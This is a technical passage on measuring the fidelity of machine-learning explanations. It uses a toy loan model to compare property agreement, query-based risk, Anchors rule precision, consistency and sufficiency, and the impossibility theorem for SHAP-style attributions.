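Negations don't solve the problem of repetition. Paraphrasing a property can still change the agreement rate without adding any information about the lender. Suppose we add ten paraphrases of "high income is necessary" to the original six properties, such as "nobody without a high income gets a loan". Agreement between the model and the surrogate rises from 3 of 6 properties (50%) to 13 of 16 (81%). Adding ten paraphrases of "group has no effect" instead would lower it to 3 of 16 (19%).

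One fix is to count two statements as the same property if they are true of exactly the same functions. That removes paraphrases, but someone still has to choose which properties to include, and including all of them makes the measure useless. Each property corresponds to the set of functions that have it, and in the toy lender example there are 2^256 such sets. For any two different functions, exactly a quarter of these sets contain both, a quarter contain neither, and half contain just one. Every imperfect surrogate, including "reject everyone" and one that reverses every decision the lender makes, therefore scores 50% on all three measures.

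The weights must therefore come from the purpose of the explanation, and from whoever decides that purpose, rather than from the mathematics. Someone who reports only output agreement has also chosen weights. This choice weights the output on each input by how common that input is, and gives no separate weight to any other property.

### Explanations as answers to queries

The most developed approach related to the property-based view treats an explanation as a statistical estimate, which first requires defining what the explanation is supposed to estimate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes this approach, arguing that many methods find plausible explanations even in neural networks with random weights. It compares this problem to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations.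 A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because the analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number.

The definition has three ingredients: a probability distribution over queries, a set of admissible explanations, and a measure d of the error in an answer. A query is any well-defined question about the model, including what would happen if someone changed one of its internal values. The risk of an explanation is its average error:

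risk(E) = mean over queries q of d(M's answer to q, E's answer to q)

If every query is about whether a property is true, and d is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then 1 − risk is property agreement. The formula also allows graded answers. For example, the answer to "how far apart are the two groups' approval rates?" is 25 points for the lender's model and zero for the surrogate. Precision doesn't fit the formula because it is measured only over properties that hold in the explanation, whereas risk uses the same queries for every candidate.

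Several measures for explanations of a network's internals are special cases. One tests a circuit, a part of the network that supposedly produces some behaviour. Researchers switch off everything else and compare the network's outputs before and after. Another tests whether the network carries out a simple algorithm. Researchers copy an internal value from the network's run on one input into its run on another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions, called interchange-intervention accuracy, is exactly 1 − risk when all such swaps are equally likely.

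A low risk doesn't guarantee that an explanation is the right one, because others may have an equally low risk. *The Dead Salmons* calls a task identifiable if only one admissible explanation achieves the lowest risk, and argues that the most common tasks in the field are not identifiable. Its smallest example is a network that copies a yes/no input X to two internal units, A and B, and outputs "yes" if either unit is on. In one explanation the output comes through A, in another it comes through B, and in a third it uses both. All three predict every output correctly. Choosing the simplest explanation would rule out the third, which is the correct one, and would still leave a tie between the other two, which are the same except that A and B are swapped.

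Better queries rule out both explanations. If an experimenter forces A on, the network always outputs "yes", but the explanation that mentions only B predicts that the output will still follow X, which is wrong whenever X is "no". Forcing B on refutes the explanation that mentions only A. Adding queries can only shrink the set of explanations that answer every query correctly, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

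The same problem affects the six properties of the lender. Four of the 256 functions match the model on all six:

| Approve when | Output agreement with the model |
|---|---|
| income is high, and debt is low or the applicant is in the group | 100% |
| income is high and the applicant is in the group | 87.5% |
| income is high, and debt is low or the applicant is outside the group | 75% |
| income is high and the applicant is outside the group | 62.5% |

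The last two functions favor the wrong group. An explanation could therefore describe the lender as discriminating against members, when it favors them, and still get a perfect score on all three property measures. Adding the property "members have a higher approval rate" rules out both functions. Adding "high income and low debt are enough for approval" as well leaves only the model itself.

Once researchers have fixed the three ingredients, they can objectively identify the explanation with the lowest risk, but the choice of ingredients is not itself objective. *The Dead Salmons* concedes that researchers could choose queries that make a favored explanation win, and asks them to report the choice so that readers can judge it. It also asks them to report the whole set when several explanations do equally well. The framework isn't meant for exploratory research or for studies of what people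 understand from an explanation.

### Comparison with chance

A score is also hard to interpret without knowing what a worthless explanation would get. *The Dead Salmons* recommends applying the same method to copies of the network with random weights. If B is the number of random copies, the estimated p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

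The smallest possible value with 20 copies is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a modest number is enough for the usual 5% threshold.

The paper applies this test to probes, simple models used to predict information from a network's internal values. In one experiment, probes used the layers of the language model BERT to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When probes predicted parts of speech instead, only those on BERT's middle layers did better than probes on the random copies.

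A third experiment used pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The representations entering the first layer accounted for about 45% of the variation in these coordinates. After passing through layers with random weights, they still accounted for about 38%. The final layers of the trained model did significantly better than the layers with random weights.

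These results don't show that BERT lacks information about sentiment or grammar. Much of the information about parts of speech is already present in the representations of individual words, and it remains after they pass through random layers. The comparison with random layers separates what training added to the layers from what was already there. A comparison with guessing would attribute both to the network's computation.

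A similar check for the lender uses random explanations instead of random models. A function drawn at random from the 256 agrees with the model on an average of 3.3 of the six properties, or 55%. The surrogate agrees on only three, which is slightly worse than chance. Most functions lack regularities like these, so they usually match the model on the three properties that the model lacks. On individual outputs, the surrogate agrees with the model 87.5% of the time, compared with an average of 50% for a random function.

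### Claims with evidence

An average over properties can hide an important claim that is false. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, avoid averages by requiring evidence for every claim. They represent the model as a graph of computational steps and divide it into parts. Each part needs a hypothesis about what it does and evidence that the hypothesis is true. By this standard, a list of attribution scores isn't an explanation because it contains no claim about the model's behaviour, although it might be evidence for such a claim.

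For example, part of a medical model might compute β₁(age − 50)² + β₀, where β₁ is positive. Researchers could hypothesise that this part creates a U-shaped risk curve with its minimum at age 50. A mathematician can prove this from the formula, since the slope is zero at 50 and increases with age. When a part is too complicated for a proof, researchers can remove it and see whether the U shape disappears. Merry and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments show only that a claim is consistent with the observed behaviour, and that unusual inputs might still contradict it.

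Merry and colleagues require a verified claim for every part of a model and for every combination of parts, up to the model as a whole, because the same parts could combine in different ways. For instance, the effects of age and blood pressure might add up or multiply. They call a model inherently explainable if such a complete set of claims exists. This condition is sufficient, but they don't claim that it is necessary. They report a full explanation of PREDICT, a regression model that doctors in New Zealand use to estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease. Such a model is much easier to explain than a large neural network.

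For the toy lender, one claim would cover the step that checks for low debt or group membership, and another would cover how the model combines the result with income. The claim "group has no effect" would fail verification, no matter how many true claims accompanied it. The criterion also replaces the weights with a requirement that verified claims cover every part of the model, but those claims can be uninformative. For example, "this step outputs either 0 or 1" is true but tells a reader almost nothing. Merry and colleagues also require an explanation to serve its purpose, but someone has to specify that purpose, just as someone has to choose the weights.

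### The case for properties, and the choices that remain

The best argument for the property-based view is that people rarely want an explanation just to predict the next output, since they could run the model for that. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) lists questions they start with, such as whether to trust a model's predictions or whether the model relies on spurious artifacts in an image. It argues that researchers seldom discuss how the quantities they compute relate to such questions. Writing down the properties requires them to. It also lets an auditor weight "group has no effect" by its importance, without overstating how common the decisive applicants are.

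The auditor must still decide how exact the match has to be. Khosrowi's *Getting Serious about Shared Features* raises this problem for Weisberg's account of scientific models. Sharing a feature could mean having an identical feature, one that is close enough in quantity, or one that is sufficiently similar, and Khosrowi argues that each option faces significant challenges. If a surrogate has an approval gap of 24 points and the model's gap is 25, they share the property "members have a higher approval rate" but not "the gap is 25 points". Graded errors avoid this sharp cutoff but require a common scale, so someone has to decide how many points of error in the approval gap are as bad as a false claim that low debt is necessary.

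Averaging is also a choice, and it lets many trivial truths make up for a serious falsehood. Shanklin and colleagues' functional allows other ways to combine scores, provided that improving one score never lowers the total. Taking the worst score meets this condition, as does a rule that fails an explanation if any of a short list of essential statements is false.

All of these measures also require that someone can find out which properties the model has. For the toy lender, looking at eight rows is enough. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, describes two ways to create similar conditions for real methods. Researchers can apply an explanation method to a model simple enough to read, or train a model on artificial data designed to make it reason in a known way. In the second case, they also have to check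 that the model learned the intended reasoning. Success in such tests is encouraging, but it doesn't establish what is true of a model that nobody can read. For such a model, researchers may be unable to prove a claim such as "group has no effect", however many tests they run.

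## Fidelity as a probabilistic guarantee on the prediction

A claim about one decision is weaker than a claim about the whole model. An applicant who asks why she got a loan may only want to know which facts about her were enough to get it. The fidelity of an explanation is then the probability that the reasons it gives are enough to produce the prediction.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who developed LIME, used this measure in Anchors (2018), a method that explains a prediction with a rule such as "income is high and debt is low". Let x be the explained input and z a random input from D. Two numbers then describe the rule:

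rule precision = P(M(z) = M(x), given that the rule holds for z)

coverage = P(the rule holds for z)

Precision concerns other inputs, since we already know the prediction for x. The applicant learns from precision what the model predicts for other people who share the facts in the rule, and from coverage how many such people there are.

Take the applicant with high income and low debt who is outside the group. The model approves her loan. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally likely, the possible sets of reasons for this approval score as follows:

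| Stated reasons | Coverage | Rule precision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 3/8 |
| high income | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| low debt | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| outside the group | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **high income, low debt** | **1/4** | **1** |
| high income, outside the group | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| low debt, outside the group | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| all three | 1/8 | 1 |

The first row is the baseline, because 3/8 of all applicants get a loan. As with output agreement, only improvement over this baseline counts in a rule's favor.

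Suppose we take a rule to mean that the model approves every kind of applicant the rule covers, and we check this using statements about single outputs. Property precision then equals rule precision, and property recall equals coverage times rule precision. For "high income and low debt", precision is 1 and recall is 2/8, as before.

### From certainty to high probability

An abductive explanation is a minimal rule with precision 1. This applicant has only one, "high income and low debt". The guarantee has no exceptions, much like that of a certified region around x, where every input gets the same output.

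Exact guarantees tend to need long rules. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) give the example of a loan approval whose abductive explanation has to fix six facts, including the age of the account, citizenship and two years of employment. They cite psychological research suggesting that people can process only four or five interacting variables at once. In the same example, a rule with only two conditions, an income of at least 65,000 and debt payments of at most 30% of income, has a 2% chance of being wrong about an applicant who meets both. Most readers would prefer the shorter rule, even with that risk.

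A probabilistic abductive explanation therefore requires a minimum precision instead of certainty. An analyst can set that minimum and look for the fewest facts that reach it, or set the number of facts and look for the highest precision.

Adding a true fact to an explanation can weaken a probabilistic guarantee. "High income" guarantees the toy applicant's approval with probability 3/4. Adding the fact that she is outside the group lowers the probability to 1/2, because group membership is one of the two ways to qualify once income is high. An exact guarantee can't weaken this way, because if everyone who shares certain facts gets the same decision, so does everyone who shares those facts and one more.

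This makes exact explanations easier to shorten. An algorithm can start with all the facts, try removing each one once, and put it back if the guarantee fails. A fact that has to be put back would still be necessary after other facts are removed, so one pass finds a minimal explanation, though not always the shortest one.

With a threshold of 70%, one pass can give the wrong answer. Suppose the algorithm tries to remove debt first. The remaining conditions, "high income, outside the group", reach only 50%, so it puts debt back. It then removes group but cannot remove income, so it returns "high income and low debt", although "high income" alone reaches 75%.

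A second pass would correct this mistake, but repeated passes can also get stuck. Suppose a lender approves everyone except applicants who meet exactly two of three conditions, and an applicant meets all three. Removing any one condition from the full list lowers the precision from 1 to 1/2. With a threshold of 60%, the algorithm therefore keeps all three, even though an explanation with no conditions has a precision of 5/8. To be sure of finding the smallest explanation, an algorithm may have to compare sets of conditions of every size.

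### Why the smallest explanation is hard to find

In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) worked out how hard this search is. They call a set of features δ-relevant if the prediction stays the same with probability at least δ when those features are fixed at their values in x and all the others are drawn at random. They ask whether a given yes/no function and input have a δ-relevant set of at most k features.

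With 100 yes/no features, there are about 75 million sets of five, any of which might be the answer, and calculating the precision of just one set exactly may mean counting over 2^95 inputs. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the problem is complete for the class NP^PP for any δ from 1/2 up to, but not including, 1. NP contains search problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. In NP^PP, even checking a solution can require deciding whether a majority of exponentially many cases satisfy a condition. According to *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019), researchers assume that this class is much harder than NP or PP alone.

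The proof starts from the standard hard problem of deciding whether the first k variables of a formula can be set so that most settings of the remaining variables make it true. Wäldchen and colleagues build a new function with two copies of each of those k variables and explain an input in which every first copy is 0 and every second copy is 1. If the two copies of any variable disagree, an extra random variable makes the output a coin toss, so only the cases where all copies agree can raise the probability above one half. Including a first copy in the explanation therefore amounts to setting that variable to 0, and including a second copy amounts to setting it to 1. An algorithm that could find the explanation would also solve the original problem.

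Sampling removes much of the second difficulty. About a thousand random inputs are usually enough to distinguish a precision of 95% from one of 90%, and exact counting is necessary only when the true precision is very close to the threshold. Wäldchen and colleagues formalise this by ignoring sets whose precision falls in a small gap just below δ, which makes checking a set easy.

Finding the shortest set remains hard even then. Listing all d features gives an explanation at most d times as long as the shortest one. The paper proves that no fast algorithm can guarantee an explanation within a factor of d^(1−α) of the shortest length, for any α above zero, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. With 10,000 features and α = 0.1, that factor is about 4,000, so the theorem rules out even very weak guarantees.

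These are worst-case results, and a particular lender's model may be easy to explain. But the hardness extends beyond neural networks, as Koriche and colleagues cite similar results for decision trees, the standard example of a readable model. A tree is easy to follow to its output, but finding the smallest set of facts that makes that output likely can still be infeasible.

### What the precision of an anchor measures

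Anchors avoids the exact problem by building rules one fact at a time. It keeps the most promising candidates, estimates their precision from samples, and stops when the precision of one candidate exceeds a threshold (95% by default) with high confidence. It can always reach the threshold, since a rule that lists every feature of x has precision 1. Koriche and colleagues point out that the rule is not guaranteed to be short.

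*Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, 2019) checked the precision that Anchors reports. It used binarized neural networks, in which weights and internal signals are either −1 or 1. Such a network can be translated into a logical formula whose solutions correspond to inputs and their predictions. Counting solutions then gives a rule's precision, which is the fraction of solutions satisfying the rule that have the original prediction.

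The networks predicted income from census records, loan decisions on the Lending Club website and reoffending by people released from North Carolina prisons. For each data set, the team explained 300 random predictions. Anchors reported an average precision of about 0.99. The counts were lower, and these are the average differences:

| Data set | All inputs that satisfy the rule | Only those near the original |
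|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Reoffending | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Census income | 0.34 | 0.20 |

An input is "near" the original if it differs from it in at most half of the features that the rule does not fix. Anchors did better on near inputs, as expected of a method designed for local explanations, but its figures still differed from the counts by about 20 points on two data sets.

The counting was approximate, because exact counting was infeasible even for these small networks. At the settings used, each count has only an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. This guarantee alone is too loose to rule out a precision of 0.99. Narodytska and colleagues rely instead on earlier tests in which the typical error was about 4%, and on that basis the differences they found are large enough to be convincing.

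The meaning of these differences is less certain, because the count gives equal weight to every combination of feature values, including combinations that no real person has. If Anchors samples values in proportion to how often they occur in the data, it estimates precision under a different distribution, and both numbers could be right. A reported precision of 0.99 is hard to interpret without the distribution used to compute it.

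### Scoring every explanation that a method gives

Rule precision scores a single explanation, while Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, use two averages to score a whole explanation method. Suppose a model labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra".

- **Consistency** looks at all the photographs that receive the explanation "contains a zebra" and asks how many the model also labels "savannah".
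- **Sufficiency** looks at all the photographs that contain a zebra, including those that receive another explanation such as "contains a baobab tree", and asks the same question.

The method's scores are averages over photographs drawn from D. For rules, sufficiency equals average rule precision. It is unrelated to the deletion test of the same name, in which a low score is good.

Consistency and sufficiency can differ. Suppose someone explains the three approvals in the toy example with "high income", every rejection of a low earner with "low income", and the one rejection of a high earner with "high debt and outside the group". No explanation accompanies two different decisions, so consistency is 1. But "high income" also applies to the rejected high earner, so sufficiency is 3/4 for each of the three approvals and 1 for each of the five rejections. The average is 29/32, or about 0.91.

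Consistency is the weaker requirement. Dasgupta and colleagues show that it equals the accuracy of a person who sees only the explanation and guesses the output, choosing each possible output as often as it occurs with that explanation. A method that explained every approval with "blue" and every rejection with "green" would be perfectly consistent. SHAP is also perfectly consistent. Its scores always add up to the output minus a fixed constant, so inputs with identical scores have identical outputs. A reader can therefore recover the output from the scores and still misread individual scores in all the ways Bilodeau and colleagues describe.

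When a decision tree serves as a surrogate, each explanation is the path to a leaf. All inputs in that leaf, and no others, receive that explanation, so consistency and sufficiency are equal. The toy surrogate scores 7/8 on both. That average includes the path "high income and high debt", which explains rejections with a precision of only 1/2, and this lower number is the relevant one for an applicant who receives that explanation.

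#### Dependence on the population

Both measures change with D even if the model and the explanation method stay the same. A simplified explanation of an animal recogniser can ignore marsupials in North America, but not in Australia. Dasgupta and colleagues showed this effect by randomly splitting census records into two populations, one with more high earners than the other. Of four explanation methods, Anchors had the highest consistency in one population (0.93), and a version of SHAP with rounded scores had the highest in the other (0.89). A ranking of methods from one population can therefore be wrong for another.

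#### Estimating the scores

To estimate either score, Dasgupta and colleagues draw n inputs and take each in turn. Among the other inputs that share its explanation (or, for sufficiency, to which its explanation applies), they calculate the share with the same prediction. They count an input as zero if there are no others to compare, and average the results. The mean squared error of this estimate is at most

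4/n + (sum over explanations π of p(π) · e^(−(n−1) · q(π)))²

where p(π) is the share of inputs that receive π and q(π) is the share on which it is tested. The second term comes from explanations too rare to appear twice in the sample.

The number of different explanations therefore determines how much data the estimate needs. For a method with 64 possible explanations and a typical error of 0.1, this bound requires about 510 inputs in the worst case. The paper's simpler formula gives about 438,000 for the same case, so it is not very useful for planning a test.

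In one experiment, each decision tree was used as its own explanation, so the true scores were exactly 1. The estimate was accurate with few samples for a tree with 64 leaves, but for a tree with 2,048 leaves it needed 4,300 samples to reach even 0.9.

Another experiment used a linear model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, with four ways of highlighting words as the explanation:

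| Highlighted words | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Words chosen by Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| All words | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The order of the first three rows is reassuring, because the first word of a review should explain little. Highlighting the whole review, in the last row, has true scores of 1, but the estimator returned zero because no two reviews were the same and there were no matches to compare.

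No estimator can fully solve this problem. Dasgupta and colleagues construct two explanation methods that give the same explanations on every finite sample, although one has perfect scores and the other scores 0.5. We can test a method's explanations only if it reuses them. Grouping similar explanations helps, but unpredictably. Rounding SHAP's scores raised its estimated consistency from 0.02 to 0.95 on the census data but left it at zero on a chess data set.

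### Output agreement as a route to precision

Rule precision is hard to optimize, while output agreement is easy to estimate and improve, so a link between them would be useful. Koriche and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Blanc, Lange and Tan that provides one for decision trees. If a tree agrees closely with a model, the path a random input takes through the tree usually gives reasons with high precision. Some paths can still have low precision, such as the one in the toy surrogate with a precision of only 1/2.

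Koriche and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds for each input x and also covers numerical outputs. They code each yes/no feature as +1 or −1 and explain the output with a list of weights, at most k of them nonzero. The weighted sum for x must equal the model's actual output, a condition they call anchoring. For example, a borrower's interest rate of 8% might break down into −3 points for low debt and +11 for a short credit history. A rule that only named the two features would not show that one lowers the rate and the other raises it.

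Two errors are defined for outputs between −1 and +1. Here w·z is the weighted sum for input z, and A is the set of inputs with the same weighted sum as x.

relevance error = mean of (M(z) − M(x))² / 4 over inputs in A

fidelity error = mean of (w·z − M(z))² / 4 over all inputs

If the model only answers yes (+1) or no (−1), each changed prediction contributes exactly 1 to the relevance error. When A contains just the inputs that share the cited features, relevance error is one minus rule precision. Fidelity error is the kind of squared difference that LIME minimizes. Inside A, anchoring makes the explanation's output equal M(x), so the fidelity error splits into two parts:

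fidelity error = P(A) · relevance error + P(not A) · mean error outside A

The toy applicant with high income and low debt who is outside the group shows how much the split can matter. One explanation gives income and debt a weight of 1/2 each, and another gives income a weight of 1. Both sums equal +1, the code for approval.

| Weights | P(A) | Relevance error | Mean error outside A | Fidelity error |
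|---|---|---|---|---|
| income 1/2, debt 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| income 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |

The two explanations have the same fidelity error, but every applicant who matches the first explanation's reasons is approved, while a quarter of the applicants who match the second explanation's reason are not. All of the first explanation's errors are on people unlike this applicant, so she has no reason to care about those errors.

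A low fidelity error still limits the relevance error, because the part inside A can't exceed the total. Koriche and colleagues draw inputs near x by flipping each feature with a fixed probability, which shrinks as a parameter σ grows. They prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k · fidelity error

With five weights, the factor is 32 if all inputs are equally likely. It falls to 4.8 at σ = 1, where about a quarter of the features flip, and to 1.3 at σ = 3. The bound does not hold in reverse, so an explanation with excellent relevance can still have a high fidelity error, and minimizing fidelity error can miss it.

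Koriche and colleagues also prove that finding the weights with the lowest relevance error is NP^PP-hard for neural networks, so their algorithms minimize fidelity error under the anchoring condition instead. Within two minutes, an exact solver found weights and proved them optimal on every data set with up to 69 features, but almost never on those with 149 or more. An approximate algorithm took less than 0.15 seconds on every data set, with nearly the same errors.

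They compared both algorithms with LIME on neural networks trained on 16 data sets, explaining ten inputs from each with five weights and σ = 1. LIME had a lower fidelity error on most data sets, but a higher relevance error than the exact solver on 15 of the 16 and the same error on the other. On a credit-approval data set, the relevance errors were 0.043 for LIME and 0.007 for the solver. LIME doesn't require anchoring, and in all 160 cases its weighted sum differed from the prediction it was explaining. In 7 of the 80 classification cases the difference was more than 1, enough to indicate the opposite class.

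Ten inputs per data set is a small sample, and the errors varied a lot between inputs. But the result held on 15 data sets, so it is unlikely to be an accident. It is good evidence that choosing explanations by their average agreement with the model can favour those with less reliable reasons.

The results are less encouraging for short explanations in general. The solver's average relevance error fell below 5% on only one of the eight classification data sets. On another, more than a fifth of matching inputs got a different prediction. Explanations with better relevance may exist, since the solver was minimizing something other than relevance error, but nobody has a practical way to find the best ones for large networks.

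The theoretical bound is also far above the measured error. For the credit-approval data, the bound on the relevance error is about 0.51, while the measured value was 0.007. Once an explanation is fixed, testing it on fresh inputs from A gives a much better estimate of its precision.

### Sufficient reasons and actual reasons

An explanation can make a prediction highly probable even if it gives reasons the model did not use. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and 97% of applicants from one district have incomes high enough for approval. "Lives in that district" then explains an approval with 97% precision, although the model does not use addresses. Rudin's hypothetical surrogate has the same flaw, because it gives race as the reason for the predictions of a model that does not use it.

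An analyst can exclude such proxies by treating all combinations of feature values as equally likely. A feature that the model ignores then has no effect on precision, so a minimal explanation never includes it. However, the resulting probabilities describe an artificial population. Sampling realistic applicants gives probabilities that apply to real people, but allows proxies into explanations again.

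In the experiments of Dasgupta and colleagues, Anchors produced a rule to explain why a model predicted that a farm worker earned at most $50,000. The rule had an estimated precision of 98% and cited his level of education, his lack of capital gains and "fnlwgt", a statistical weight that the census bureau attaches to each record. The model may have relied on that weight, which would be a defect worth knowing about, or the search may have included it because it happened to go with low predicted incomes. It is hard to tell which, because a precision of 98% is compatible with both.

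Even an explanation that holds for every possible input doesn't show how the model reached its output. Suppose the toy lender's program checks income first, then group membership, and checks debt only if the applicant is outside the group. For an applicant with all three features, "high income and low debt" is a correct abductive explanation, but the program approved the loan without reading the applicant's debt. A program that checks debt before group membership would make the same decisions for everyone, but would have approved this applicant without reading group membership. Rule precision depends only on outputs, so every explanation has the same score for both programs. Finding out which one the lender runs requires reading the code or intervening on its intermediate steps.

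## Fidelity as what a reader can correctly infer

Rule precision and output agreement compare an explanation with the model, but they don't measure what readers conclude from the explanation, and readers act on those conclusions. An applicant who sees a positive score for "years in current job" may stay with her employer to improve her rating. If more years would lower her rating, the explanation has misled her, even if the software calculated the score correctly. Fidelity can therefore also mean how reliably a reader draws correct conclusions about the model.

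Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader as someone running a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is a property of the model, such as "near this applicant, the output rises with years in the job". The alternative is a rival property, such as "the output falls". The reader sees only the attribution for this applicant and then decides, perhaps with the help of a coin toss, whether to reject the null hypothesis. Two numbers describe the reader's method:

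specificity = lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis, over all models for which it is true

sensitivity = lowest probability of rejecting it, over all models for which the alternative is true

Sensitivity and specificity are worst cases over many possible models, whereas property precision is an average over the properties of one model. A reader who ignores the attribution and rejects at random 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Guessing at any rejection rate gives a sum of 1, so the sum must be above 1 for a reader who has learned something reliable from the attribution.

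### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sum cannot exceed 1 for SHAP, Integrated Gradients or any other attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus its baseline average. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

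The theorem also assumes that the feature varies continuously around the applicant's value and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the reader is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that behave in either of the two ways inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size are usually rich enough.

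A model with one feature is enough to show why the theorem holds. Suppose a lender's rating depends only on t, the applicant's years in the job, and the baseline is uniform from 0 to 10. For an applicant with 5 years, completeness fixes the attribution score for t as the output at 5 minus the average output over the baseline.

| Output | Direction near 5 years | Score | Score if the output is 0.25 lower outside 4–6 years |
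|---|---|---|---|
| t/10 | rises | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 − t/10 | falls | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1/2 | flat | 0 | 0.2 |

In all three models, the output at 5 and the average output are both 0.5, so the score is 0. The last column changes only the outputs for people with less than 4 or more than 6 years. These people make up 80% of the baseline, so the average falls by 0.2 and the score rises by 0.2, although the outputs near the applicant stay the same. Changing the size of the shift can produce any other score. Linearity extends the example to models with many features, since such a model may ignore all but one.

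For any local behaviour and any attribution score, the general proof constructs a model that has both. Two models with opposite behaviour can therefore have the same score, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell them apart. If the reader rejects the null hypothesis with probability r after seeing that score, specificity is at most 1 − r and sensitivity is at most r.

The theorem covers any question about how the output varies with a feature inside the neighbourhood, such as whether an applicant should raise or lower something, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. It doesn't cover methods that look only near the input, such as LIME or the gradient. In a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient shows with perfect specificity and sensitivity whether the output responds to a feature.

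Trained models might never look like the counterexamples behind a worst case over all models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average for a very simple class, the functions ax^n − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at x = 1 the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the model between 25% and 50% of the time. The result as printed lacks a condition, because a baseline concentrated at 0.87, close to the input, meets the printed conditions but gives the wrong sign only about 1% of the time. For quadratic functions, the result holds if the baseline has an average of zero, and the error rate is then about 30%.

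Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets, and found the true answers by changing one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

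### Querying the model, or knowing more about it

The theorem limits what a reader can learn from the scores, but anyone with access to the model can change the feature and look at the output. Suppose the output moves by at most one point for each one-point change in a feature, and the reader wants to know whether a change of up to five points could move it by a full point. Three evenly spaced queries are enough, because every value in the range is less than one point from a query. If any value moves the output by a full point, the nearest query must show some movement too.

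The number of queries grows quickly when several features can change together. With ten features, testing every combination of three values per feature would take 3^10, or 59,049, queries. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a random search needs roughly 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%. They also note that the impossibility theorem still holds when a model's output can change only at a limited rate, so the limit helps someone who queries the model but not someone who reads SHAP scores.

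A reader can also do better by knowing what kind of model it is. Bilodeau and colleagues remark that every method recovers the behaviour of a linear model exactly, but this depends on how the reader uses the score. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its slope times its distance from the baseline average. If the lender's output is t/10, an applicant with 3 years gets a score of −0.2, although more years would raise her rating. To find the slope, the reader has to divide the score by the applicant's distance from the average, which is −2. For an applicant exactly at the average, as in the table, the score is always 0, so the reader cannot work out the slope from it.

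### Rules for reading scores

Zhou and colleagues measure how well the conclusions that readers draw from a handful of explanations hold in general. They applied SHAP to a model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and in one review the word "memorable" had a score of 0.48. A reader might conclude that more positive words have scores at least as high. ExSum, their framework, turns this conclusion into a rule with a predicted range of scores and measures three things:

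coverage = share of all words to which the rule applies

validity = share of those words whose scores fall in the predicted range

sharpness = 1 − probability that a random word's score falls in the range

The rule about words more positive than "memorable" covers 1.6% of words. These are the other two measures for two predicted ranges:

| Predicted range | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 to 1 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
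| −0.01 to 1 | 90.4% | 28.6% |

The reader's conclusion is almost always wrong. Widening the range makes the conclusion right, but it then predicts little more than that positive words seldom have negative scores. More than a third of words like "the" and "of" also have scores outside the expected near-zero range (−0.05 to 0.05).

Zhou and colleagues then spent about three hours writing nine rules that together cover every word. On new sentences the rules had a validity of 89%, but their ranges were so wide that a random score would have fallen inside them about 74% of the time. Even careful study therefore gave only a rough understanding of the scores.

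Validity measures how well a rule fits the scores, not how well it fits the model's outputs. If a faulty method gave every word a score of zero, the rule "every score is zero" would be perfectly valid but reveal nothing about the model.

Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, extend validity to things that are not single input features, such as an object in a photograph. One of their hypotheses is that when a road scene contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, at least 80% of the total attribution falls on the crossing. Validity only counts how many images meet this threshold. To capture how similar the explanations are, the team picks a reference image that fits the hypothesis and measures each explanation's distance from it, for example as the difference in the crossing's share. They then compute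 two more measures:

- **Coherence** is the median distance from the reference. A small median means that most explanations are alike.
- **Discrimination** is the probability that an image that fits the hypothesis is closer to the reference than one that does not.

Their best test of coherence used two question-answering models with a known difference. One had trained only on passages with the answer in the first sentence, while the other had seen answers throughout the passage. The hypothesis was that the first sentence receives at least a certain share of the attribution. The biased model's explanations stayed close to the reference for thresholds up to 50%, while the other model's varied much more, so coherence distinguished the two models.

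High discrimination is weaker evidence, because the distance and the hypothesis often depend on the same number. If the reference image has the largest share on the crossing, ranking images by closeness to it gives the same order as ranking them by share, so discrimination is perfect whatever the model does.

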